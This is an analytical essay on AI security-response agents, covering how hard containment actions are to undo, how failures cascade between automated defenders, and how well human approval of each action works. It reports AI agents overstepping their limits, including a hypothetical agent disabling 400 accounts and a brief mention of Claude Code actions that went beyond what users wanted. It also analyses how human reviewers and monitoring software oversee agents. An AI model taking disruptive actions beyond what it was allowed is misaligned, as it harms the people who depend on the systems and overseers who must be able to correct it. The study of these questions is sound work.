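Companies that sell automated response often say that customers can undo what it does. SentinelOne lets customers decide where its AI acts alone, and says staff can override every action (Help Net Security, *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*, 2026). Microsoft says security teams can undo every automatic action taken by its attack disruption feature. But some actions take much more work to undo than others.

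| Action | How to reverse it | What the reversal needs | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating a computer | Release it from the security console | A connection between the computer and the console, or an administrator who can run a script on the computer | Work that was in progress, including on other machines that used this one |
| Quarantining a file | Run a restore command on each affected computer | Administrator rights and a way to reach each computer | Unsaved work in programs that the quarantine stopped, and some files from network folders |
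| Disabling an account | Enable it again in every system where it was disabled | A sufficiently powerful role in each system | Open sessions, and scheduled jobs that failed in the meantime |
| Blocking a domain | Remove it from the block list | Access to the firewall or filter, and time for computers to discard saved results | Messages, orders or updates that failed and that no program sent again |
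| Deleting data | Restore it during a holding period or from a backup | A copy that the deletion did not reach, and time to copy it back | Anything that changed after the backup |

Isolation seems the easiest action to reverse, since a button in the console releases the computer. But Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* warns that computers behind some web proxies may not recover, and that those that send all their traffic through a virtual private network lose contact with Defender's cloud service once isolated. Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* describes a repair in which an administrator downloads a script made for the stuck computer, copies it over and runs it there. Each script expires after three days. This is manageable for one laptop, but after a large mistaken isolation, administrators would have to repeat it on every stuck computer, much as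 in the McAfee cleanup.

Besides moving a file, quarantine in Microsoft Defender stops programs that are running and deletes related settings in the Windows registry. Microsoft doesn't say that the restore command puts those settings back.

Reversing an action may require more power than taking it. Defender can automatically stop a user from reaching other computers, but according to Microsoft, only a Global Administrator, one of the most powerful roles in its cloud identity system, can lift the restriction early. Releasing a computer from isolation, on the other hand, can be too easy. Cisco lists Machine.Isolate as the permission needed for the release, so a program given that permission to isolate computers could also reconnect one that someone had isolated for good reason.

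Account actions often come in groups, and re-enabling the account reverses only one of them. Pondurance's automated service can end a user's sessions, revoke their tokens and make them set up multi-factor authentication again, according to Help Net Security's *Pondurance MDR Essentials uses autonomous SOC to tackle AI-driven attacks* (2026). Even if this was a mistake, the user still has to sign in everywhere and repeat the setup. If an agent did this to 500 employees, the help desk could be busy for days. Actions with similar names can also differ in whether they can be undone. In Okta, "Disable" is reversible, while Microsoft describes "Deactivate" as permanent.

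When an action takes time to work, the delay can mislead an agent into doing more than it needs to. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) explains that administrators can revoke refresh tokens, which keep a user signed in over time, but not access tokens already issued, which last an hour by default. In the finance example, the agent might therefore revoke the refresh tokens, see that the account is still reading files and conclude that the action failed. If it then isolated the file server, it would stop work across the company to end access that would soon have ended anyway. Waiting is also risky, since an intruder could copy a lot of data in an hour.

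### Why a reversible action can still cause an outage

An outage lasts until someone notices the problem, finds the cause, reverses the action and gets everything running again. Making an action easy to undo shortens only the reversal. In the Cloudflare outage, almost half the time had passed before anyone knew the cause.

Undoing an agent's action does not always undo its consequences. Suppose an agent disables an account at 2 a.m. because the account is copying employee records. The account belongs to the payroll program, and the copying is part of the monthly payment run. At 9 a.m. someone notices that the payments have not gone out, and by 10 a.m. an administrator has re-enabled the account with one click. But the bank's deadline was 8 a.m., so everyone gets paid late.

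Railway's 48-hour delay protects data but doesn't keep a service running. In another support thread, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a customer tried to use a deleted volume during the delay and could not reach the data. Railway's automated reply explained that the volume is effectively frozen for that period. Had the delay existed in April, PocketOS would still have lost access to its database until someone cancelled the deletion, though probably for minutes or hours instead of days.

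Large restorations can take days even when every file is safe. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* gives a rate of about 10 million objects an hour, or roughly four days for a billion. Restoring from an older backup also loses recent work, which is why PocketOS was missing three months of reservations. Continuous archiving reduces that loss. The setup in Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* sends each database change to separate storage, so a customer can restore the database to the moment just before a mistake. The guide also recommends that customers practice restoring, since they can't otherwise know that a backup works.

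An action can also be set to expire. Microsoft Defender's automatic isolation has a time limit, after which the computer reconnects, and its automatic restrictions on users end within five days. Expiry undoes a mistake even if nobody has noticed it or has the right role to correct it. It also lets an intruder back in if the containment was correct and nobody has finished the cleanup. A short limit therefore makes most sense for a server that many people use, where an hour offline disrupts a lot of work and someone is likely to investigate quickly. An employee's laptop can stay isolated much longer, because a mistake there inconveniences only one person.

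## How one wrong action spreads through connected systems

The harm from a wrong containment depends on which other systems need the target and how soon they fail without it. Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents around such connections in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

### Perrow's theory

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the control room's readings were confusing and partly contradictory, so the operators acted on a mistaken idea of the reactor's state. For example, they thought one light meant that the valve had closed, when it showed only that the valve had been signaled to close.

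Perrow argued that nobody could have foreseen how the faults at the plant would combine, and that better parts or more careful operators would not have ruled out such combinations. He called this kind of accident "normal" because it follows from how a system is built, even if it happens very rarely.

Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways operators did not foresee and cannot easily see. Perrow's signs of it include parts that serve several purposes at once, unintended feedback loops, and operators who must infer what is happening from indirect readings. In the opposite kind of system, which he called linear, a fault affects the next step in a familiar sequence, and everyone can see where the fault is.

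In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads quickly and leaves people little slack or time to intervene. They can't delay the process or change the order of its steps, and they have substitutes only where designers provided them. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause the work or improvise.

Perrow combined the two properties in a grid, placing industries on it by his own judgment:

| | Linear | Complex |
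|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |
| **Loosely coupled** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research companies |

Charles Perrow expected normal accidents mainly in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He thought the organizations running them face contradictory demands. People close to a problem need freedom to investigate and improvise because the system is complex, but tight coupling requires central control and rehearsed responses, since improvised actions can interfere with one another.

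Perrow argues that adding safety devices doesn't necessarily help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest of the system. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that the builders had added late as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Safety devices can also encourage people to take more risk. Perrow observed that ships with radar tended to go faster in fog.

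### Where automated response belongs on the grid

Without automated response, an ordinary company network is probably complex but loosely coupled. Its systems affect one another in obscure ways, but staff often have time to work around a fault. An automated playbook that isolates computers tightens the coupling because it acts within seconds. It adds less to the complexity, since an engineer can read its steps.

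Like an automated playbook, a response agent acts quickly, but its choice of action is hard to predict and depends on logs and alerts, which are indirect evidence of what is happening. Its actions also change what other security tools see. If it can reach the identity server, which checks passwords, it can affect every system that requires sign-in.

A network belongs in the upper right of the grid if its agents can isolate identity servers or disable administrators' accounts. Agents that can isolate only employees' laptops barely change its position, because few other systems depend on a laptop. The grid shows how failures spread, not how severe they are, so a company in the same quadrant as a nuclear plant does not face the same danger to life.

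Perrow's contradictory demands apply to agents too. A company wants an agent to have enough freedom to investigate an unfamiliar attack, but two agents with that freedom can work against each other unless something coordinates them.

### A cascade from one isolated server

Suppose a company checks every password on one identity server in its office. Its cloud services, including the console that controls its endpoint software, pass each sign-in to that server. One response agent handles alerts about computers and another handles alerts about accounts.

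- **2:00 p.m.** A new backup program copies the account database from the identity server. Attackers steal passwords in much the same way, so the first agent isolates the server.
- **2:01 p.m.** People who have already signed in can keep working for now. Programs that sign in every few minutes begin to fail and try again.
- **2:08 p.m.** Applications have logged failed sign-ins for 400 accounts. The logs don't say whether a password was wrong or the identity server was out of reach. Monitoring software raises alerts for password spraying, an attack that tries a few common passwords on many accounts.
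- **2:10 p.m.** The second agent investigates. It finds failures on hundreds of accounts, all coming from a handful of application servers, which fits the alert. It disables the accounts through the cloud identity service.
- **2:15 p.m.** The administrators try to release the identity server but can't sign in to the console. Their accounts are among the 400, because they had been trying to sign in ever since the trouble started.

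The administrators now have to reconnect the identity server, which checks passwords, and re-enable the disabled accounts before the affected people can log in. An administrator who logged in to the console that morning might still be able to reconnect the server, provided the second agent has not also ended existing sessions. Otherwise the company needs an emergency account that works without the identity server and that neither agent can disable.

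Everything after 2:00 could have happened in the same way even if the first agent had been right. Isolating the server would have been a defensible choice if an intruder really had been copying the database.

The damage spreads in three ways. Shared dependencies spread it from the server to every program that needs a sign-in. The second agent makes it worse by mistaking the effects of the first agent's action for an attack. The administrators then can't undo either action because they have lost the recovery path. Not every outage involves all three. Cloudflare's R2 outage involved shared dependencies and a lost recovery tool, but no second defender that mistook the failures for an attack.

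Each route also needs its own fix. If the logs had recorded an unreachable server differently from a wrong password, the second agent might have left the accounts alone, but still nobody could have signed in to payroll. With a separate sign-in for the console, the administrators could have released the server within minutes, but 400 accounts would still have needed attention.

### Counting the services that depend on a target

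An agent could estimate the damage from shared dependencies before it acts by consulting a dependency graph, which records which services need which others. Here is a small one for the same company:

| Service | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Cloud sign-in | Identity server |
| File server | Identity server |
| Email | Cloud sign-in |
| Security console | Cloud sign-in |
| Payroll | Cloud sign-in and file server |
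| Warehouse system | File server |
| Public website | None of these |

To find the blast radius of an action, a program starts with the target and adds every service that depends on it. It then adds every service that depends on one of those, and continues until it finds nothing new. Isolating the identity server stops six services: cloud sign-in and the file server directly, then email, the security console, payroll and the warehouse system. Isolating the file server stops only payroll and the warehouse system.

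Suppose nobody recorded that cloud sign-in depends on the identity server. The program then finds only the file server, payroll and the warehouse system, so one missing entry cuts the count from six to three. The program also misses the loss of the security console, which the company would need to reverse the action.

Distant dependencies are the easiest to miss. Suppose a graph includes each true link with probability q, independently of the others, and only one chain of k links connects a service to the target. The program then finds that service with probability q^k. With 95 percent of links recorded, it finds 95 percent of direct dependents but only about 81 percent of those four links away.

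Software can build much of the graph by monitoring which computers communicate. This works well for connections that programs use every day, but a few weeks of monitoring could miss those used by an annual tax program or a recovery tool that nobody has needed yet. The graph also has to show which services have a replacement, such as a second identity server, and whether that replacement is working now.

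Even a complete graph would have shown that isolating the server would stop sign-ins, but not that a second agent would respond by disabling 400 accounts. Predicting that response requires knowing how each automated defender reacts to failures, which is hard when the defender is a language model.

The problem can also affect ordinary security repairs. In *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026), Amit Shah, head of the software company InstaLILY AI, says that an AI tool may find a weakness in seconds without identifying what else the fix will break.

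### When defenders react to one another

Feedback depends on how many further actions each action causes. Call the average g. It is roughly the number of alerts that an action raises, multiplied by the chance that a defender acts on each one. If g stays below 1, the expected total, including the first action, is

1 + g + g² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − g)

If each action triggers an average of g further actions, the expected total, including the first action, is two when g is 0.5 and ten when g is 0.9. When g is 1 or more, the expected total keeps growing until the defenders run out of targets or someone stops them.

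The same agent can be stable in one part of a network and unstable in another. Suppose it acts on 1 percent of harmless alerts. If isolating a laptop raises two such alerts, that action causes an average of 0.02 further actions (g = 0.02). If isolating the identity server raises 400, it causes an average of four. Because the 400 alerts look alike, the agent's errors are probably correlated, so it might usually take no further action but occasionally take hundreds.

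In practice, g changes during an incident. Disabling an ordinary employee's account might raise no alerts, while disabling an account that runs dozens of programs could raise many. The simplest way to reduce g is to give all defenders a shared record of recent containment actions. An agent that knew the identity server had gone offline at 2:00 would have had an obvious explanation for the failures that followed. An attacker might still fool it by timing a real password attack to coincide with an isolation.

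### Two cascades in November 2026

Microsoft and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had large outages on consecutive days in November 2026. Neither outage involved a containment action against a suspected attacker, so they are evidence about how failures spread but not about how agents choose targets.

On November 12, people around the world lost access to email on Microsoft 365. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that handle connections to its email service. The defect surfaced when maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect.

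Microsoft introduced the defect in a fix it began installing in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Load tests did not reveal it because they used different traffic patterns and less powerful machines. The Teams traffic had moved about 15 hours before the outage as a routine resilience measure, so a dependency graph from the previous day would have been out of date.

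When gateway servers stopped responding, Microsoft's systems automatically sent their traffic to the remaining servers. If a share s of the servers fails and total traffic stays the same, the load on each remaining server is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − s). At the start, 14 percent of the servers were offline, which would multiply the load by about 1.16. In less than two hours, more than 80 percent were unresponsive, which would multiply it by more than 5. Another safeguard, meant to keep problems in one part of the network from spreading, also failed.

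El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that Microsoft recognized only at 19:20 UTC, three hours after the outage began, that it had lost too many servers and was not facing a surge in traffic. Each server then had to go through five steps, including two restarts. Waiting traffic overwhelmed many of the servers that came back. The main disruption lasted nearly 24 hours.

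This is close to what Perrow described, because the automatic rerouting that normally keeps email working spread the failure. Email was also loosely coupled in one useful respect, since messages waited in queues, and Microsoft extended the retry period from 24 to 48 hours. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) says that no email was lost. Microsoft now plans to divide its gateways into smaller zones and change how it redistributes traffic.

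The next day, the FAA stopped flights across the United States. Its contractor L3Harris had been replacing an old copper line with fiber at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told Congress that technicians had tried and failed to install a new router on October 21. He said they had trouble again on November 13 because of a flaw in the fiber line, but a technician "forced it through" (MPR News, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026). This set off a flood of messages over a backup copper line. L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router.

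Older equipment on the network became unstable when it received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Radar and radio communications became unreliable at 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centers. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. Eastern time, nearly five hours after the trouble began. To stabilize the network, L3Harris blocked the El Dorado site and another in Amarillo, Texas, where a recently installed router had also behaved abnormally. The FAA switched off the broadcasting function on the routers at both sites and on about 60 similar routers. In this case, these measures stopped the problem from spreading because the engineers had traced the excess traffic to its source.

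### Did hurried security fixes cause the November outages?

JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing transactions on November 16, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost its classified network the next day. The Wall Street Journal linked the run of outages to pressure on security teams. AI tools now find flaws faster, and *What’s Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026) describes an "avalanche of software patches" and sleepless nights for the staff who install them. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that, according to the Journal, most of the organizations blamed upgrades that went wrong. But an upgrade is not necessarily a security fix, and the evidence for haste varies a lot between cases.

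The best evidence concerns the NSA. In October, the FBI, the NSA and CISA told organizations to fix two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most websites, or take systems offline. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said publicly that systems had failed to restart properly after this patching, including at the NSA. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that the agency mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". Both statements could be true, since installing a patch can be part of scheduled maintenance.

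JPMorgan blamed "a software bug in on-premise hardware systems", according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*. It said other banks were affected only in transactions with JPMorgan. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* cites an FBI official who traced the problem to software the bank had released that day. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that badly installed patches were linked to the outages at both the NSA and the banks. Three unnamed sources gave the Washington Sun a similar account, which Stanciuc's publication did not verify. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, states the patching explanation as fact, which goes beyond JPMorgan's statement.

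| Outage | Cause given by the organization | Cause attributed by others | Evidence of a hurried security fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, November 12 | A hidden defect from a July fix, exposed by heavy traffic and reduced capacity | None with published evidence | Weak; the fix had been in use for months |
| FAA, November 13 | A router installed by force on a flawed line | L3Harris: incompatible routers | None; the installation may have been hasty, but it replaced an old phone line |
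| JPMorgan, November 16 | A software bug | FBI official: a new software release; Warner's office: botched patches | Second-hand |
| NSA, November 17 | A problem during routine maintenance | Clayton: PHP patching | Strong but unconfirmed by the NSA |

The pressure to patch quickly is well documented. Microsoft's November update fixed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). In The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), the security executive Yuval Itzchakov says that companies often install emergency fixes within hours, without full testing, in components that everything else depends on. The same article reports that attackers were known to have used 1,363, or 1.4 percent, of the about 100,000 flaws that researchers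 had published in 2026. Defenders can't know in advance exactly which flaws attackers will use, but most don't justify the same hurry.

Some people thought that so many failures in one week must have a common cause. T.J. Marlin, the head of Guardrail Technologies, told the Los Angeles Times for *It's not fine* (2026) that coincidence was "statistically improbable". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said each outage had a different cause, according to WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*. A possibility between these two views is that organizations with no technical connection all made mistakes while hurrying to patch the same flaw. That could explain the outages at the NSA and perhaps the banks, but not the problem with the FAA's router.

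None of this shows a response agent causing an outage, and El Cronista reports that Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause of its own outage. But companies would face the same pressure when deciding how much an agent may do alone. The government's advice to take unpatched systems offline was sensible for a person who could weigh one system against another, but an agent that applied it literally could shut down every website a company runs on PHP.

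Advance notice might prevent some feedback. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin wants companies to share more information before large patches take effect, as Matishak (2026) reports in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*. An agent that knew a bank was installing new software at noon would be less likely to mistake the resulting errors for an attack.

### Can careful organizations avoid normal accidents?

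Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, disputed Perrow's pessimism by studying organizations that ran hazardous systems with few serious accidents, such as US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Carrier crews trained constantly and checked one another's work. In busy periods, authority passed to whoever understood the problem best, whatever their rank, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing that looked unsafe.

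*The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, compared the two views using the history of US nuclear weapons. Sagan found many close calls, some involving safety measures. In 1968, for example, a B-52 bomber crashed near Thule air base in Greenland. Part of its job was to confirm that the base's missile-warning radar was intact. If the bomber had hit the radar, the United States could have lost contact with both at once, which might have looked like the start of an attack. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fit the record better, though supporters of the other view can point out that none of these incidents led to an accidental nuclear war.

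The Berkeley findings are only partly encouraging for security teams. Carrier crews land aircraft every day, but a company may never have lost its identity server. Rehearsing that loss would help administrators recover, but it would probably not help them intervene in a 15-minute cascade, because they would spend most of that time finding out what was wrong.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), MIT engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues argue that both camps confuse reliability with safety. A system can do exactly what its designers specified and still cause harm, or stop working without hurting anyone. In its ground stop, for example, the FAA gave up reliable service to keep passengers safe. Leveson also thinks Perrow relied too heavily on the weaknesses of redundancy, meaning backup parts, because engineers can also remove a hazard altogether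 or redesign a system to loosen its coupling.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) explains how her approach works. Engineers first define the losses they want to prevent. They then identify hazards, the states of the system that could lead to those losses, and either design them out or make sure the system can recover. For the company in the example, one loss would be that nobody can reverse a containment action. The hazard is that automated defenders can disable every account able to release the identity server. If the company keeps one such account that the defenders cannot disable, it can recover from this cascade and from others that end the same way, including some that nobody has imagined.

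This is more useful than being told that accidents are inevitable. It also fits much of Perrow's advice. He recommended making systems simpler and less tightly coupled where possible, and abandoning only those that were too dangerous and too hard to change. But the method depends on someone choosing the right losses and having authority over every defender, which may be difficult when the agents come from different vendors.

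Kroll and colleagues also argue that disasters can be foreseen, because people often knew of the dangers and failed to act. The FAA case partly supports them. Bedford was surprised that one router could disrupt so much of the network, but the failed installation in October was a warning that something was wrong at the site.

### Can anyone test the theory?

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has argued that Perrow's terms are too vague to measure and that his theory explains few real accidents. He doubted that it explained even Three Mile Island. The kind of valve that stuck open there had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, so better management might have prevented the accident. The theory can also lead to circular reasoning. After an outage, almost anyone can find an unexpected interaction and call the system complex, and if there is no outage, a defender can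 say that it has not happened yet.

Microsoft's outage shows how hard the classification is. It could be a normal accident, because several ordinary conditions combined with a safeguard that made matters worse. But it could also be the failure of one part, because the outage would not have happened without the defect.

A few researchers have tried to measure complexity before looking at accidents. In a 2001 study of oil refineries, Frederick Wolf found that the more complex ones had more accidental releases of hazardous substances. This supports Perrow's theory, although complex refineries may just have more equipment that can leak.

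For response agents, the theory makes at least three predictions that a company could check:

- A more accurate agent should cause fewer outages, but its rare mistakes on shared servers should do just as much damage.
- Adding a second automated defender should make some outages larger, even if each defender performs well when tested alone.
- A short delay before acting on an identity server should prevent more damage than the same delay before acting on a laptop.

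To test the second prediction, a company could build a copy of its network, isolate the identity server, and count the services and accounts that stop working. It could run the test several times with one agent active and several times with both, then repeat it with a laptop as the target. Perrow's theory implies that adding the second agent will change the count greatly for the server but only slightly for the laptop. If it makes no difference in either case, the company could predict the damage from the dependency graph alone and would have little need for the theory.

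## Whether a person approving each action is enough

The cascade that began with the isolated identity server required two bad decisions, ten minutes apart. Per-action approval, which requires a person to authorize each containment action before it runs, would have given someone a chance to stop both. It is the most common arrangement in Darktrace's survey. How well it protects depends on whether that person has the time and evidence to disagree with the agent.

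### One approval at 3:14 a.m.

Suppose the agent handling the finance alert needs approval for each containment step. At 3:14 a.m., it proposes disabling the finance manager's account. The night analyst sees the request and the agent's summary, which accurately describes the rented server and the opened folders. She doesn't see the message in which the manager gave a contractor permission to move the files, because the agent never looked for it. She would have to start her own investigation to find it, so she checks the internet address and approves the request at 3:18.

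As before, disabling the account leaves the connection to the file server open, so at 3:20 the agent proposes isolating the server. Isolating it could stop work across the company, but the request looks like the last one and comes from an agent she has just agreed with. If she takes another four minutes, the two reviews will have used eight of the 29 minutes that, by CrowdStrike's figures, an intruder takes on average to reach a second machine.

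The approver might also be away, and the company has to decide beforehand what the agent does then. If the agent waits, the copying continues. If it acts when a timer runs out, the approval step only delays the action briefly. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a mode in which software reviews each action, and it turns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that if there is no user to ask, the run ends. That is a sensible default for coding, since an unfinished program rarely hurts anyone, but a response agent that stops before it has contained an intrusion leaves the intruder connected.

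### How many reviewers, and how many mistakes

Suppose a company's agents make 60 proposals an hour and each proposal takes four minutes to review. That is 240 minutes of work per hour, which fully occupies four reviewers. If one of them takes a break or gets a difficult case, a backlog forms, and they have no spare time to clear it.

With a fifth reviewer, proposals would wait an average of just over two minutes before anyone opened them, according to a standard queueing formula, and an approval would take about six minutes in all. A sixth reviewer would cut the wait to about half a minute. The formula assumes proposals arrive at random, but an attack would probably produce many at once, so waits would be longest then. Keeping five reviewers on duty around the clock takes at least 21 people working 40 hours a week. Fuchs cites a SANS survey in which two-thirds of SOC teams already could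 not keep up with their work.

Even fully staffed reviewers will miss some mistakes. If agents make N proposals, a share w of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones, then

wrong actions that still run = N × w × (1 − c)

With 200 proposals a day, 10 of them wrong, and a catch rate of 60 percent, reviewers stop six wrong actions and approve the other four. The reviews take 800 minutes a day, which is more than two hours of work for each wrong action stopped.

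### How often people accept wrong advice

The 60 percent is an assumption. The real figure depends partly on automation bias, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it.

Microsoft ran the most relevant experiment on its own agent, which classifies emails that employees have reported as phishing. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, divided 167 professional analysts into three groups and gave each analyst 25 real emails to classify. One group worked without the agent. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons. The third received the emails in the order the agent had chosen, without knowing about the agent. The agent had classified all the emails correctly, so Bono planted two errors in each set by labeling one harmless email malicious and one malicious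 email harmless, each with a plausible explanation.

Analysts shown the agent's false "malicious" verdict agreed with it 54 percent of the time. Analysts without the agent called the same kind of email malicious 48 percent of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts were not rubber-stamping these verdicts. Bono may be right, but each analyst saw only one such email, so the trial could have missed an effect of 20 percentage points. Either way, a company relying on approval needs reviewers to reject wrong proposals, and these reviewers accepted more than half of them, apparently because the emails fooled people too.

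The agent had a much clearer effect when it labeled an attack harmless. Analysts who saw that label missed 46 percent of the attacks, compared with 17 percent for those working alone. Per-action approval does not protect against this error, because an agent that labels an alert harmless proposes no action to review.

The trial paid analysts partly by score, with four points for recognizing a malicious email and one for recognizing a harmless one. This may have made them more willing to call an email malicious. An organization that wants reviewers to prevent outages would also have to reward them for refusing bad containment actions.

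Advice can also help people more than it harms them. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave 58 participants a language model to consult about phishing emails or network traffic. None of the participants in the intrusion task were professional analysts. In 28 cases participants corrected a wrong answer after the model gave the right one, and in eight they abandoned a right answer for the model's wrong one. In the phishing task, confident wording raised the odds that a participant would follow the advice nearly fivefold. An agent that sounds equally sure about every containment would therefore deprive reviewers of a cue they use.

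Experts seem to resist wrong advice better than most people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimates that cadets at the US Military Academy followed an AI system's wrong advice on easy identification tasks 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine tested online workers who had little reason to be careful.

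In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images. They dropped a correct judgment after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone must be higher. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

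Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organizations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* and found that over-reliance on language models was a central concern. Most rejected using them for core decisions such as incident analysis. The practitioners worried mainly about missing attacks, which is a different danger from approving a wrong isolation.

### What approval rates in coding tools show

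Coding tools provide far more data on how people approve an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, up from 93 percent in the company's earlier article, but rejected 39 percent of plans.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. In the example with 200 proposals, a perfect reviewer would approve 95 percent. A reviewer who caught 60 percent of the wrong proposals and approved every correct one would approve 97 percent, the same rate as Claude Code's users. To find out how good reviewers are, someone has to know which proposals were wrong.

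Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid testers in an artificial coding environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Software that Anthropic built to replace these approvals blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

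Anthropic published these results while making that software the default. The testers also had no files of their own to lose, so a developer working on a real product might do better than they did. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In an earlier test, its software missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

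Many users eventually stop reviewing each action. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, an Anthropic study found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. That share rose to more than 40 percent by the time users had completed 750 sessions.

The same thing can happen in security. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes analysts who at first manually checked every suggestion from an assistant called CyberAlly, then intervened only when necessary as it proved accurate. This saves effort while the assistant stays accurate, but a model update could make it less accurate. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study in a working SOC, analysts reused an AI companion's output in the closing report in more than 90 percent of cases. This shows they found the output useful,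 but reusing text in a report is a much smaller commitment than disconnecting a server.

Security reviewers might do better than the coding testers because their job is to be suspicious, and a proposal to isolate a server is closer to a plan than to one of a hundred routine commands. But a developer usually knows the project the agent is changing, whereas an analyst may have no idea what a server does. The catch rates below come from very different tasks, so they indicate a range of possibilities and do not predict what a SOC would achieve.

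| Catch rate | Source | Wrong actions that run, out of 10 proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | The assumption in the calculation above | 4 |
| 46% | Analysts shown a false "malicious" verdict in Bono's trial | 5.4 |
| 13.6% | All of Anthropic's testers | 8.6 |
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | 9.5 |

### When the delay costs more than the mistake

Approval prevents some wrong containments, but it also delays correct ones. Let p be the share of proposals that are right and c the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch. W is the cost of a wrong containment, D is the average cost of making a correct one wait, and R is the cost of the review itself. Approval is worthwhile when

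(1 − p) × c × W > p × D + R

This leaves out correct actions that reviewers refuse, which would count further against approval.

With 95 percent of proposals right and a 60 percent catch rate, the left side is 0.03 × W. If wrongly isolating a laptop stops one person working for an hour, each review takes four minutes and saves just under two on average, so approval would waste time even if the delay did no harm. If wrongly isolating a file server stops 500 people working for an hour, each review saves 15 hours of work on average, which justifies it unless the delay does more damage than about 16 hours of lost work.

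The result for laptops changes if the agent is inaccurate. In the earlier example with 10 real attacks among 10,000 alerts, only 9 percent of the agent's containments were right. At that accuracy, a review would save more than half an hour per laptop, so approval would be worthwhile unless delay was quite harmful.

Delay can be very harmful, though. If the time intruders take to reach a second machine followed an exponential distribution (a simple model of random waiting times) with CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes, about 19 percent of them would get there during a six-minute approval. If the company needed an hour to wake someone, 87 percent would. Francis deSousa, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, told the RSAC security conference that keeping a person in the loop is too slow for many defenses against AI agents. *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* (Witts, 2026)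 reports his claim that a breach can now take as little as thirty seconds. A response agent might not finish investigating in that time either, so attacks that fast are also a reason to use fixed rules.

The hardest cases are systems like the file server, where both a mistake and a delay would do a lot of damage.

### Three views of what people should approve

Some practitioners want a person to approve every disruptive action. That way, no one has to predict which actions will matter. At the same conference, two security engineers, Ankit Gupta of Exeter Finance and Shilpi Mittal of Tyson Foods, described building an AI assistant for their security teams. According to American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* (2026), they learned that giving the model too much autonomy breaks production environments. But the more requests people have to approve, the less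 attention each one gets. A person can also choose the wrong target, as the Cloudflare employee did.

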